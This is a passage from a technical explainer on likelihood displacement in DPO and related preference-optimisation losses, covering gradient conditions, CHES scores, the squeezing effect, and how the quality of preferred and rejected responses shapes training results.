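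The preferred log-probability falls whenever the inner product of $g_w$ and $g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so this can happen only if $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$, however similar their directions. Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected gradient is often longer. This is probably partly because a token's log-probability has a larger gradient when the token is unlikely, so lowering a response's probability tends to lengthen its gradient.

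If the middle row uses a within-pair weight (from the previous section) of $k$ instead of 1, the changes become $k-2$ for the preferred response and $2k-5$ for the rejected one. Both move in the intended direction only if $k$ is between 2 and 2.5, so Flex-DPO's 1.25 would be too small for this pair. Yuan and colleagues suggest using the ratio of the gradient lengths, $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, which is about 2.24 here. To first order, this ratio never moves either response in the wrong direction, but computing it requires measuring both gradients for every pair.

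They also trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. The log-probabilities of both responses tended to fall with DPO, as did their per-token averages with SimPO and IPO. Losses with an anchor term on the preferred response consistently raised its log-probability. These results match the formulas, but the formulas describe one small step of plain gradient descent on one pair. A real run uses an adaptive optimiser and mixes many pairs.

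### Shared wording

Gradients overlap most obviously when two responses contain the same words. For example, the preferred response might be "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one the same sentence with "negative". The words before the difference have identical contexts, so their gradients from the two responses cancel. At the differing word, DPO raises "positive" and lowers "negative", as intended, but problems arise at the words that follow.

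Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.7 after "negative". The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability, so DPO pushes the score of "sentiment" up by 0.1 in the preferred response and down by 0.3 in the rejected one. If both contexts used the same scores, the net push would be -0.2, and "sentiment" would become less likely after "positive" too. Each further shared word can add a similar loss, and over a long enough ending these losses outweigh the gain at the differing word.

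Yuan and colleagues proved a version of this, assuming that the shared words are at least as likely after the preferred word as after the rejected one. They also tested it on GPT-2 small with tweets labelled positive or negative. The log-probability of the preferred response rose when the whole response was the single word "Positive" or "Negative". It fell when the word "sentiment" followed, and fell further with a longer ending. Within a pair, the gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those of identical words were strongly aligned.

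These template sentences isolate the mechanism well, but they are a poor guide to ordinary preference data, where two answers to the same prompt usually start to differ within the first few words.

### The average log-ratio argument

*From r to Q* (2024), a follow-up to the original DPO paper, argues that a fall is to be expected for a reason that has nothing to do with gradients. Draw responses from the reference model and average their log-ratios:

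$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average can't be positive, and any change to the model makes it negative. In the three-response example with β at 1, the optimal policy raised the probabilities of B and C, the two better responses. But the average log-ratio over the reference model's outputs is -0.27, because the reference model produces A 60% of the time and A lost more than half of its probability.

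The argument so far covers all responses from the reference model. Applying it to preferred responses requires assuming that they have the same distribution as the reference model's own outputs. Fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses, as Rafailov and colleagues suggested for public datasets, makes this approximately true. The average log-ratio of preferred responses should then fall as DPO changes the model.

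The premise fails in the other standard recipe, where developers sample both responses from the SFT model and a judge picks one, because the preferred responses are then skewed towards the better outputs. In the three-response example, if developers discard pairs of identical responses and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, A, B and C make up 21%, 52% and 28% of the preferred responses. The average log-ratio of these preferred responses under the optimal policy is +0.30. The premise also fails if another model wrote the preferred responses and developers did not fine-tune the reference model on them. *From r to Q* reports a run without prior SFT in which the implicit rewards of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

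The argument also concerns an average over the full distribution of responses, while a dataset usually holds only one preferred response per prompt. A flexible model could raise the probability of every preferred response in the dataset by lowering the probability of unsampled responses, and the average would still be negative. The argument therefore applies better to new preferred responses than to those in the training set.

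*From r to Q* notes that the general argument requires likelihood to fall only on average, but concludes that preferred responses must lose likelihood if the reference model was fine-tuned on them. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) leaves out this condition and overstates what the argument shows, claiming that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of the preferred response.

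### Displacement with one prompt and one-word answers

Razin and colleagues used a simple setup to test which conditions displacement requires. Their prompts were statements that a model accepts or rejects with a single token. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, repeating this ten times. Because each run used one pair with single-token answers, neither other pairs nor words shared between the answers could cause displacement.

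The probability of the preferred token still dropped in every run. The table shows its lowest value during training, averaged over the runs, and some of the tokens whose probability rose.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" | |
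| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Razin and colleagues also found that the preferred response lost probability in base models that had not been through SFT, and when training with IPO. So none of the causes that others had proposed is necessary for this displacement, though each may make it worse.

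Training a model to answer "No" instead of "Never" can make it answer "Yes". This happens because of how the model's last layer scores tokens. The model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and stores a list of the same length for each token, the token's output embedding. A token's score is the inner product of the two lists. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the embedding of "No" minus the embedding of "Never". This subtraction largely removes what the two embeddings have in common, which is presumably negation.

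Suppose the hidden state has one dimension and the embeddings are -1 for "No", -2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The embedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is +1, so training increases the hidden state. An increase of 1 changes the three scores by -1, -2 and +1. If the probabilities started at 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, they end at 0.28, 0.03 and 0.69. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown, but "No" has lost more than half of its probability and "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

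Real embeddings have many dimensions. Across the models and word pairs that Razin and colleagues tested, the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' embeddings had a larger component at right angles to the preferred token's embedding than along it. This large component can substantially raise the probability of unrelated or opposite words.

Training also changes the embeddings, which tends to raise the preferred token's probability. For one prompt with one-token answers, Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token cannot lose probability if the hidden state stays fixed. In this setting, the upward push on the preferred token offsets the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely response moves probability to already likely outputs. The squeezing effect therefore can't explain displacement by itself.

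### Similar hidden states and the CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden states at every position matter as well. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's log-probability. The formula has the same form as the gradient condition of Yuan and colleagues, with hidden states in place of gradients, and it takes much less computation because it needs only one forward pass per response.

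It also simplifies the exact result, in which each product of two hidden states has a coefficient between -2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of these coefficients were positive on average, and set all of them to 1. The underlying theory assumes that training can adjust each hidden state freely, and it describes only the direction of change at a given moment.

The main evidence that CHES scores predict displacement comes from real data. Razin and colleagues took groups of 512 pairs, ranging from very low to very high CHES scores, from each of two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Preferred responses lost a lot of log-probability in the highest group and gained some in the lowest. Edit distance, the number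 of changes needed to turn one text into the other, had seemed to predict displacement well in controlled settings, but it did not identify the harmful pairs here.

Length accounts for some of this success. Nearly all hidden states in these models have positive inner products with one another, so a long rejected response raises the score almost regardless of its content. Pairs with high scores often had longer rejected responses. This fits the gradient analysis, since a longer response sums more token gradients and tends to have a larger overall gradient, but it means that raw CHES reflects length as well as similarity of content. Razin and colleagues divide by the lengths when they use the score to filter data.

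### Training to refuse that lowered refusal rates

In the experiment that drew most attention, Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more harmful requests, although both already refused most of them. Each model generated two responses to every unsafe prompt from the benchmark SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one. The researchers used 85% of the prompts for DPO training and the rest for testing.

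| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on the test prompts were similar. The data contained no examples that rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training on them resembles training on "No" over "Never", because the loss lowers the probability of the rejected refusal and the preferred one, which is very similar, falls with it. When Razin and colleagues trained only on these pairs, refusal rates fell as they had on the full dataset. Refusal rates also fell when they trained only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal, which is harder to explain. If probability simply moved to responses with the opposite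 meaning, making compliant answers less likely should have led to more refusals.

As a remedy, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. DPO on this subset prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell beyond that. Training on human-labelled responses from a diverse set of models caused no displacement either.

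The low-scoring pairs mostly contained one refusal and one compliant answer. The judge's labels already identify these pairs, so discarding pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers might achieve much of the benefit without CHES. The score should be more useful for general instructions, where no simple label marks two answers as equivalent. Razin and colleagues left that use to future work and do not claim that displacement is harmful in every setting.

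### Using ambiguous pairs instead of discarding them

Filtering this strictly discards almost the whole dataset. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to learn from the problematic pairs instead. Their method, ComPO, uses ordinary preference training for clear pairs. For the rest, it makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Each check gives a one-bit result, and ComPO combines these results to estimate a good direction for the update.

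The middle row of the gradient table shows why such a direction can exist where DPO fails. With gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1), DPO moves the parameters along (-1, -1), which lowers both log-probabilities. A small move along (1, -3) raises the preferred one and lowers the rejected one by equal amounts. Some move of this kind exists whenever the two gradients don't point in exactly the same direction. Finding it by trial is difficult in a model with billions of parameters, and the convergence proof for ComPO assumes that only a small share of them matters much for each update.

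Chen and colleagues published a first version in 2025 and have since added tests on Qwen3 and Gemma-3, which are newer than the models in the studies above. They report higher length-controlled win rates than existing direct methods, and likelihood changes on individual pairs that are consistent with less displacement. ComPO sets aside pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods under the reference model, which is a different criterion from CHES. A refusal and a compliant answer can have the same log-probability but otherwise be very different, and such a pair is among the safest for DPO.

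### When displacement is harmless

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. Their table includes a clear example for Llama-3-8B, where the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This was one of the largest drops they recorded, but much of the probability went to other spellings of the same word, which would serve a user just as well.

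Benign displacement should be common with long responses, because a good long answer can be worded in a huge number of ways. A model has practically no chance of reproducing one particular 200-token answer word for word, before or after training, so a fall in that answer's log-probability matters only if similar answers also become less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that when both responses in a pair lose probability, the lost probability must go to responses outside the data. Those responses include paraphrases of the preferred one as well as nonsense.

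It can also be correct for a preferred response to lose probability, since it may be a poor response that was compared with a worse one. In the three-response example with β at 0.5, the optimal policy lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.27 because most of the probability moves to the better response C. If the dataset contains only the pair in which B beats A, this fall looks like displacement, even though the policy is the one RLHF aims for. Yuan and colleagues accept that the ideal behaviour is unclear when both responses come from a model still in training. They are concerned with preferred responses that are good in themselves, such as correct solutions, human demonstrations or answers from a much stronger model.

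A higher likelihood for preferred responses does not reliably mean better outputs. SFT on the preferred responses raises that likelihood directly, yet developers still add preference training. In runs by Yuan and colleagues, SimPO lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, SimPO clearly beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for the Mistral model they fine-tuned themselves. The two results come from different datasets, so they show only that a falling likelihood for preferred responses is compatible with outputs that are judged good.

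Displacement is less likely to be harmless in mathematics. Razin and colleagues argue that almost any displacement is harmful there because few responses are correct, and they cite earlier reports that DPO lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks. Their claim is a little too strong, since a correct solution can be worded in many ways, but changing a single number can make it wrong. For both refusals and mathematics, developers can check the damage directly by sampling answers from the trained model and counting the failures.

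## Where probability goes when a rejected response is pushed down

When the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, some other text must gain it. Which text gains depends partly on softmax, the function that turns the model's token scores (logits) into probabilities. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Pushing down one token's probability changes every logit, and by different amounts.

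### One push on four tokens

Suppose a model has read "The sky is" and can continue with only four tokens. Training lowers the log-probability of "green" with one gradient step of size 1. This step lowers the logit of "green" by one minus its probability and raises every other token's logit by that token's probability.

| Next token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
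| blue | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
| clear | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| grey | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| green | 0.01 | -0.99 | 0.002 |

The probability of "blue" rises by about 0.10, although "green" started with only 0.01. More than nine tenths of the gain comes from "clear" and "grey", which the update did not target. Their logits also rise, but they lose probability because the logit of "blue" rises further and softmax depends only on differences between logits. A second step of the same size would take "blue" to 0.89 and "clear" to 0.08.

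Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They prove two things about it for logistic regression, the simplest classifier that ends in a softmax. The token under attack always loses probability, and the likeliest of the other tokens always gains. They describe what happens to the remaining tokens as trends, because it depends on the distribution. For a small step of size $\eta$ against token $k$, the log-probability of any other token $i$ changes by

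$$\Delta\log p_i\approx\eta\Big(p_i+p_k-\sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

In the example, the sum of squares is 0.538 and $p_k$ is 0.01, so another token gains only if its probability is above 0.528. Only "blue" qualifies. A more peaked distribution has a larger sum of squares, which raises this threshold. If "blue", "clear" and "grey" had started at 0.33 each, all three would have gained equally. Ren and Sutherland also found that the probabilities of both responses in a pair fall more steeply under DPO after a longer SFT stage. This fits the trend if the longer stage made the model's predictions more peaked.

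*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of simplified model, in which training on the rejected response amounts to using a negative learning rate. The paper notes that several patterns from this model also appear when researchers fine-tune real language models.

### Why unlikely rejected tokens are the worst case

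The threshold also depends on how likely the rejected token was. If the same step pushes down "blue" instead of "green", the four probabilities become 0.60, 0.28, 0.11 and 0.012, so every other token gains probability. The step also lowers the logit of "blue" by only 0.30, which is less than it lowered the logit of "green".

Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why off-policy data cause more trouble than on-policy data. A response from another model or a person often contains tokens that are unlikely under the model being trained, whereas that model's own responses consist mostly of likely tokens. In the four-token example, if training pushed down each token as often as the model produces it, the logit changes would average out to zero. On-policy rejected responses still change the logits on average, because a judge has picked out the worse responses, and that change can be useful.

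DPO's pair weight gives little protection here because it depends only on the margin, so a rejected response that was very unlikely at the start gets the same initial weight as any other. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, attributes the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that are still pushed down too strongly even though their loss is already small. Losses such as Gate-DPO limit that push.

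### Shared and separate contexts

DPO also pushes the preferred response up, and this can remove the squeezing effect completely. Suppose the preferred response continues "The sky is" with "clear" and the rejected one with "green". Both pushes then act on the same four logits. The push towards "clear" lowers the logit of "blue" by 0.70 and that of "grey" by 0.09, while the push against "green" raises them by the same amounts. The net change is +1 to the logit of "clear" and -1 to that of "green". The probability of "clear" rises from 0.20 to 0.41, and that of "blue" falls from 0.70 to 0.52.

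The cancellation requires identical contexts, so it ends once the responses diverge. The words "The sky is green" occur only in the rejected response, so every token after them receives only a downward push, and the squeezing effect operates there at full strength. The tokens after "The sky is clear" receive only an upward push.

The preferred response does not include those continuations of the rejected one, so the squeezing effect can lower the preferred response's probability only through the parameters that all contexts share. We cannot determine how strong this transfer is from the softmax calculation.

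### How an update reaches other responses

Ren and Sutherland split the effect of an update into three factors. Leaving out the sums over token positions, the change in the log-probabilities at some observed context $o$ after one DPO step is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(o)\approx-\eta\,A(o)\big[K(o,w)\,G_w-K(o,l)\,G_l\big]$$

$G_w$ and $G_l$ are the pushes from the preferred and the rejected response. Each is the model's predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the actual next token and 0 for the others, all multiplied by the pair weight. $K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, consists of inner products of gradients and measures how strongly a change of logits in one context carries over to another. $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. If both responses share a context, the two $K$ factors are equal and the predicted probabilities cancel, as in the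 "clear" and "green" case.

An experiment with handwritten digits illustrates $K$. Training a small network to recognise a picture as a 4 also raised the probability it assigned to "4" for pictures of a 9, because the two digits look alike, while its predictions for dissimilar digits hardly changed. The analysis assumes that these relative influences stay fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland checked this assumption directly for the digit network, but the full calculation would take too much compute for language models, so they tracked a lower bound.

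They then trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs from each of two common preference datasets. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of text, including the two original responses, rephrasings by ChatGPT, answers to other questions and shuffled words.

During SFT, the preferred response became steadily more likely. Similar texts rose a little at first and then fell. Under DPO, every response they tracked lost probability:

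- The rejected response fell faster than the preferred one, so the margin kept growing.
- Rephrasings of the preferred response fell faster than the preferred response itself, which still received a direct upward push.
- Rephrasings of the rejected response fell more slowly than the rejected response, but faster than rephrasings of the preferred one.

The order matches the decomposition, in which a text's probability moves with that of the response it resembles. A general decline on this scale is harder to explain by resemblance alone, since $K$ should weaken the push on texts only similar to the rejected response. So Ren and Sutherland looked for text whose probability had risen. At each position of the preferred response, they took the token with the highest probability under the model, given the preferred response up to that point. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from -113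 to -63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). For a response of 200 tokens, this would mean the typical probability of the top token rose from 0.57 to 0.73. SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred response itself by less, from -130 to -90.

This is good evidence that DPO concentrates probability on tokens that are already likely. The measurement also covers contexts from the preferred response, where the only direct push is upward, so the transfer between contexts must be substantial. The two sums contain the same number wherever the preferred response uses the top token, so the gap between them widens only because of positions where it uses a less likely token, as when "clear" and "grey" lost probability to "blue".

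Each top token is predicted from the preferred text before it, not from the previous top tokens, so together they do not form a response that the model would write. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the growing concentration explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training, but this remains a hypothesis. Eight epochs is also far more than the one epoch typical of DPO in practice. Ren and Sutherland add that developers usually give DPO a lower learning rate than SFT, which unintentionally weakens the squeezing effect.

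### Fine-tuning on both responses first

If the damage comes from pushing down unlikely text, one remedy is to make that text likely first. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, then ran ordinary DPO. They compared the resulting model with one whose SFT stage used only the preferred responses. ChatGPT and Claude 3 judged the answers, and the table shows how often the model whose SFT stage used both kinds of response won.

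| DPO epochs | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Because the extra training taught the model to write rejected answers, it was expected to make the model slightly worse before DPO, and it did. During DPO, the model overtook the baseline. Consistent with the theory, the log-probability of the top tokens dropped at the start of DPO and then grew more slowly than in the baseline, and other responses lost probability more slowly.

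The size of the benefit is uncertain, because after two epochs one judge's ratings showed a clear advantage and the other's showed almost none. The altered SFT stage also trains the model on twice as many responses, so some of the gain may come from the additional text. A control run with other extra responses would separate the two explanations. The remedy makes more sense when the rejected answer is the weaker of two reasonable ones than when it is harmful or wrong. Ren and Sutherland say that both answers are often reasonable.

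Pushing down the probability of a response can be useful. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the same kind of update occurs in machine unlearning, where developers try to remove particular knowledge from a model, and in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two halves of the DPO update. The push on rejected responses had no clear effect on the model's final behaviour on prompts like those in the training data, but it did have an effect on unfamiliar prompts later in training. The study suggests that this push may help DPO generalise better than SFT.

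### The three 3D-properties

*3D-Properties*, published at ICLR 2025, offers a different account of where the probability goes. It is named after three effects it attributes to DPO: a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, a degradation of training into merely suppressing those responses, and a dispersion of probability onto responses outside the data.

The argument for the drastic drop rests on the ratio of derivatives that Feng and colleagues also used, and it has the same weakness. The argument for degradation is that, as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to that probability goes to infinity, while the derivative with respect to the preferred response's probability goes to zero. Both limits are correct. But if β is 0.1, the preferred response has a log-ratio of 0 and the rejected one has a log-ratio of -50, the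 derivative with respect to the rejected probability is about $7\times10^{19}$ times its starting value, yet both log-probabilities have the same coefficient, 0.0007. The pair has almost stopped influencing the model in either direction. An appendix to *3D-Properties* finds, compatibly, that the gradients on individual token logits are of the same scale for both responses. It maintains that the problem still affects whole sequences, but does not derive this.

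The case for dispersion is made mostly in words rather than mathematics. The derivatives do not show that the preferred response will become less likely, or that the lost probability will, as the paper puts it, disperse at random. The squeezing effect suggests that the lost probability would instead concentrate on text that was already likely.

### The toy model

The experiments are more informative than the proofs. The first used a small neural network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses were preferred, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the training pairs. In the main run, each of the eight responses in the pairs started with a probability of 0.12, which left about 0.02 for each unseen response. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it as the rejected ones approached zero and the unseen ones gained.

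The late decline does occur, at least in this network, but the paper's derivatives do not explain it. Each response is a single output to a shared prompt, so the side effects of raising the preferred response and lowering the rejected one cancel. The decline must therefore come from the network's shared hidden layers, as it did in the one-word experiments by Razin and colleagues. Dispersion was also almost inevitable once both trained groups lost probability, because only two other responses existed.

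The researchers also varied the starting probabilities, using 0.12 to imitate on-policy responses and 0.02 for off-policy ones. The effects were mildest when both kinds of response started at 0.12. In that setting, the best response peaked at a probability of around 0.6, and little probability went to the unseen responses. The researchers say that the toy model deliberately exaggerates the effects of real training, since it is trained on the same few examples repeatedly.

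### The same four combinations in a real task

The researchers trained two models from the company Baichuan, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, on 5,826 pairs of answers to maths problems. For the on-policy pairs, the 33-billion-parameter model made eight attempts at each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. The off-policy pairs used the dataset's own solutions as preferred answers and the answers of an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as rejected ones. The log-probability changes below are averages per token. The scores are the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks on MATH*, a set of problems like those in training, and on SuperCLUE-Math, a different test.

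| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Change, preferred | Change, rejected | MATH* | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | before DPO | before DPO | | | 6.0 | 46.3 |
| 13B | on-policy | on-policy | -0.05 | -0.06 | 7.9 | 52.8 |
| 13B | off-policy | on-policy | +0.05 | -0.31 | 4.8 | 47.9 |
| 13B | on-policy | off-policy | +0.07 | -0.17 | 4.3 | 41.2 |
| 13B | off-policy | off-policy | +0.09 | -0.12 | 3.2 | 39.5 |
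| 33B | before DPO | before DPO | | | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| 33B | on-policy | on-policy | -0.003 | -0.004 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| 33B | off-policy | on-policy | +0.16 | -0.07 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| 33B | on-policy | off-policy | +0.002 | -0.31 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| 33B | off-policy | off-policy | +0.06 | -0.08 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

In seven of the eight runs, the rejected responses moved further than the preferred ones, which supports the first claim as an observation. The exception is the run that trained the 33-billion-parameter model on off-policy preferred responses and on-policy rejected ones. In that run, the preferred responses had more room to rise because they were much less likely than the rejected ones at the start.

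The third claim has weaker support. The preferred responses lost probability only when both answers were on-policy, and those runs produced the best scores, apart from one tie. In all six runs with off-policy data, the preferred responses gained probability. This also differs from Ren and Sutherland's curves, in which off-policy DPO lowered the probability of the preferred responses, although their models, data and training lengths were all different. *3D-Properties* does not report what happened to unseen responses in the real models, so its evidence for dispersion comes only from the toy model.

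The researchers attribute the success of on-policy data to the probability of rejected responses falling slowly. That fits the two on-policy runs, but in the 13-billion-parameter model's other three runs, the further that probability fell, the higher the model scored on both tests. This model's "on-policy" answers also came from the larger model in its family. The smaller model gave them an average log-probability of about -0.92 per token, compared with -0.36 for the model that generated them. Its improvement may come as much from learning from a stronger model as from where the rejected answers sat in its own distribution.

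*3D-Properties* also argues that reward models escape these problems because their loss has equal derivatives with respect to the two rewards. DPO's loss has the same property with respect to its two implicit rewards, so this property does not distinguish the methods. PPO beat DPO on six of seven measures in a test on Chinese poems and slogans with strict formal rules, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

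For the same poems, the researchers fixed β at 0.1 for the preferred response and weakened the push on the rejected response by lowering its β. Quality improved until this β reached about 0.08, but lowering it further reduced quality. They suspect that below this value training starts to resemble SFT on the preferred responses and generalises less well. In mathematical reasoning, a rejected-response β as low as 0.01 still gave better results than ordinary DPO.

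## How the training data changes the influence of each response

DPO gives both responses in a pair the same coefficient, but one of them can have nearly all the influence on the trained model. This is clearest when the preferred responses stay fixed and the model being trained generates the rejected ones.

In the three-response example, the model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Suppose C is the preferred response in every pair and the rejected response is sampled at random from the model. The table shows how each push changes the three logits for a step of size 1.

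| Push | Share of pairs | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C up | 100% | -0.6 | -0.3 | +0.9 |
| A down | 60% | -0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| B down | 30% | +0.6 | -0.7 | +0.1 |
| C down | 10% | +0.6 | +0.3 | -0.9 |
| Average of the downward pushes | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the four-token example, random samples from the model make the downward pushes cancel, so all the net change comes from raising C.

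Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove an approximate version of this for language models, in which the DPO gradient is close to the gradient of SFT on the preferred responses, plus a KL penalty. The approximation requires all pairs to have nearly the same pair weight, which is true only while margins are small.

To test the result, they trained Tulu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model on the same preferred responses with either SFT or this online form of DPO. With prompts from UltraFeedback, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 35.8% with SFT and to 37.6% with DPO. On four other benchmarks, the two methods differed by less than a point.

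### Varying one side at a time

Offline datasets rarely use random samples from the model as rejected responses, so Pan and colleagues also measured how much each side matters there. They collected five responses to each prompt from various models, and a reward model ranked them from best to worst. They then ran DPO on different combinations, again starting from the Tulu 3 SFT model. These are the results for UltraFeedback:

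| Preferred / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU (knowledge) | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 12.7 | 62.1 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| best / worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| best / low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| best / medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| best / high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| high / worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| medium / worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
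| low / worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, improving the preferred response from low to best adds 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst adds only 2.9. Both changes also widen the gap between the two responses, so neither isolates the effect of quality. Comparing best/high (preferred/rejected) pairs with low/worst pairs is better because both combine neighbouring ranks. Training on the best/high pairs scores 7.8 points higher.

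Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred responses dominates. The AlpacaEval 2 results support this, but the results on the other benchmarks are less one-sided. The corresponding gains are 3.4 and 2.3 points on MMLU, and 6.1 and 3.5 on TruthfulQA. GSM8K scores don't rise steadily with the quality of the preferred response, although the paper describes a steady rise on every benchmark.

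SFT on the same best responses almost matched best/worst DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but scored 3.2 points lower on MMLU and 5.1 points lower on TruthfulQA. This also suggests that rejected responses matter, though AlpacaEval 2 barely measures what the model learns from them.

A further experiment separates quality from the gap more carefully. When the preferred responses stayed the same, widening the average gap from 1.3 to 4.5 units of the reward model's score added 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, and widening it from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4. When the gap stayed roughly constant, raising the preferred responses' score by 2.2 units added 8.7 points, and raising it by 3.0 units added 7.1. Each unit of quality therefore added 2.3 to 4.0 points, and each unit of gap added 0.3 to 0.9. Keeping the gap constant means improving the rejected responses too, so the larger gain comes from improving both responses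 in each pair. But changing only the rejected responses had little effect, so the preferred ones are the more likely source of the gain.

### What the optimal policy implies

The theory behind this work starts from the distribution $\pi_w$ of preferred responses and the distribution $\pi_l$ of rejected ones. If the dataset draws the two responses in each pair independently from these distributions, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

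$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula doesn't require people's choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model. But independence is a strong assumption, because when a judge compares two responses, their preference for one depends partly on the other.

Pan and colleagues take the formula to mean that the preferred responses limit what DPO can achieve. In the special case where β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the best policy is exactly $\pi_w$, and they call it unreasonable to expect much better responses than the preferred ones. In general, though, the formula is symmetric, so doubling a response's share of the preferred data has the same effect as halving its share of the rejected data. The usual β of 0.1 also raises the ratio of these shares to the tenth power,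 which can take the policy far beyond $\pi_w$.

Here is an example with only two possible responses, one correct and one wrong, and a model that is correct 60% of the time before training:

| Source of preferred responses | Source of rejected responses | Best policy, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| correct 40% of the time | correct 20% of the time | correct 80% of the time |
| correct 90% of the time | correct 80% of the time | correct 77% of the time |

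In the upper row, both sources are worse than the model, and SFT on the preferred responses would lower its accuracy towards 40%. But DPO improves the model, because correct answers are twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones. The strong pair in the lower row gives a slightly worse result. So the formula predicts that weak data can improve a stronger model, and doesn't show that the quality of the preferred responses matters most.

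### Weak responses over weaker ones

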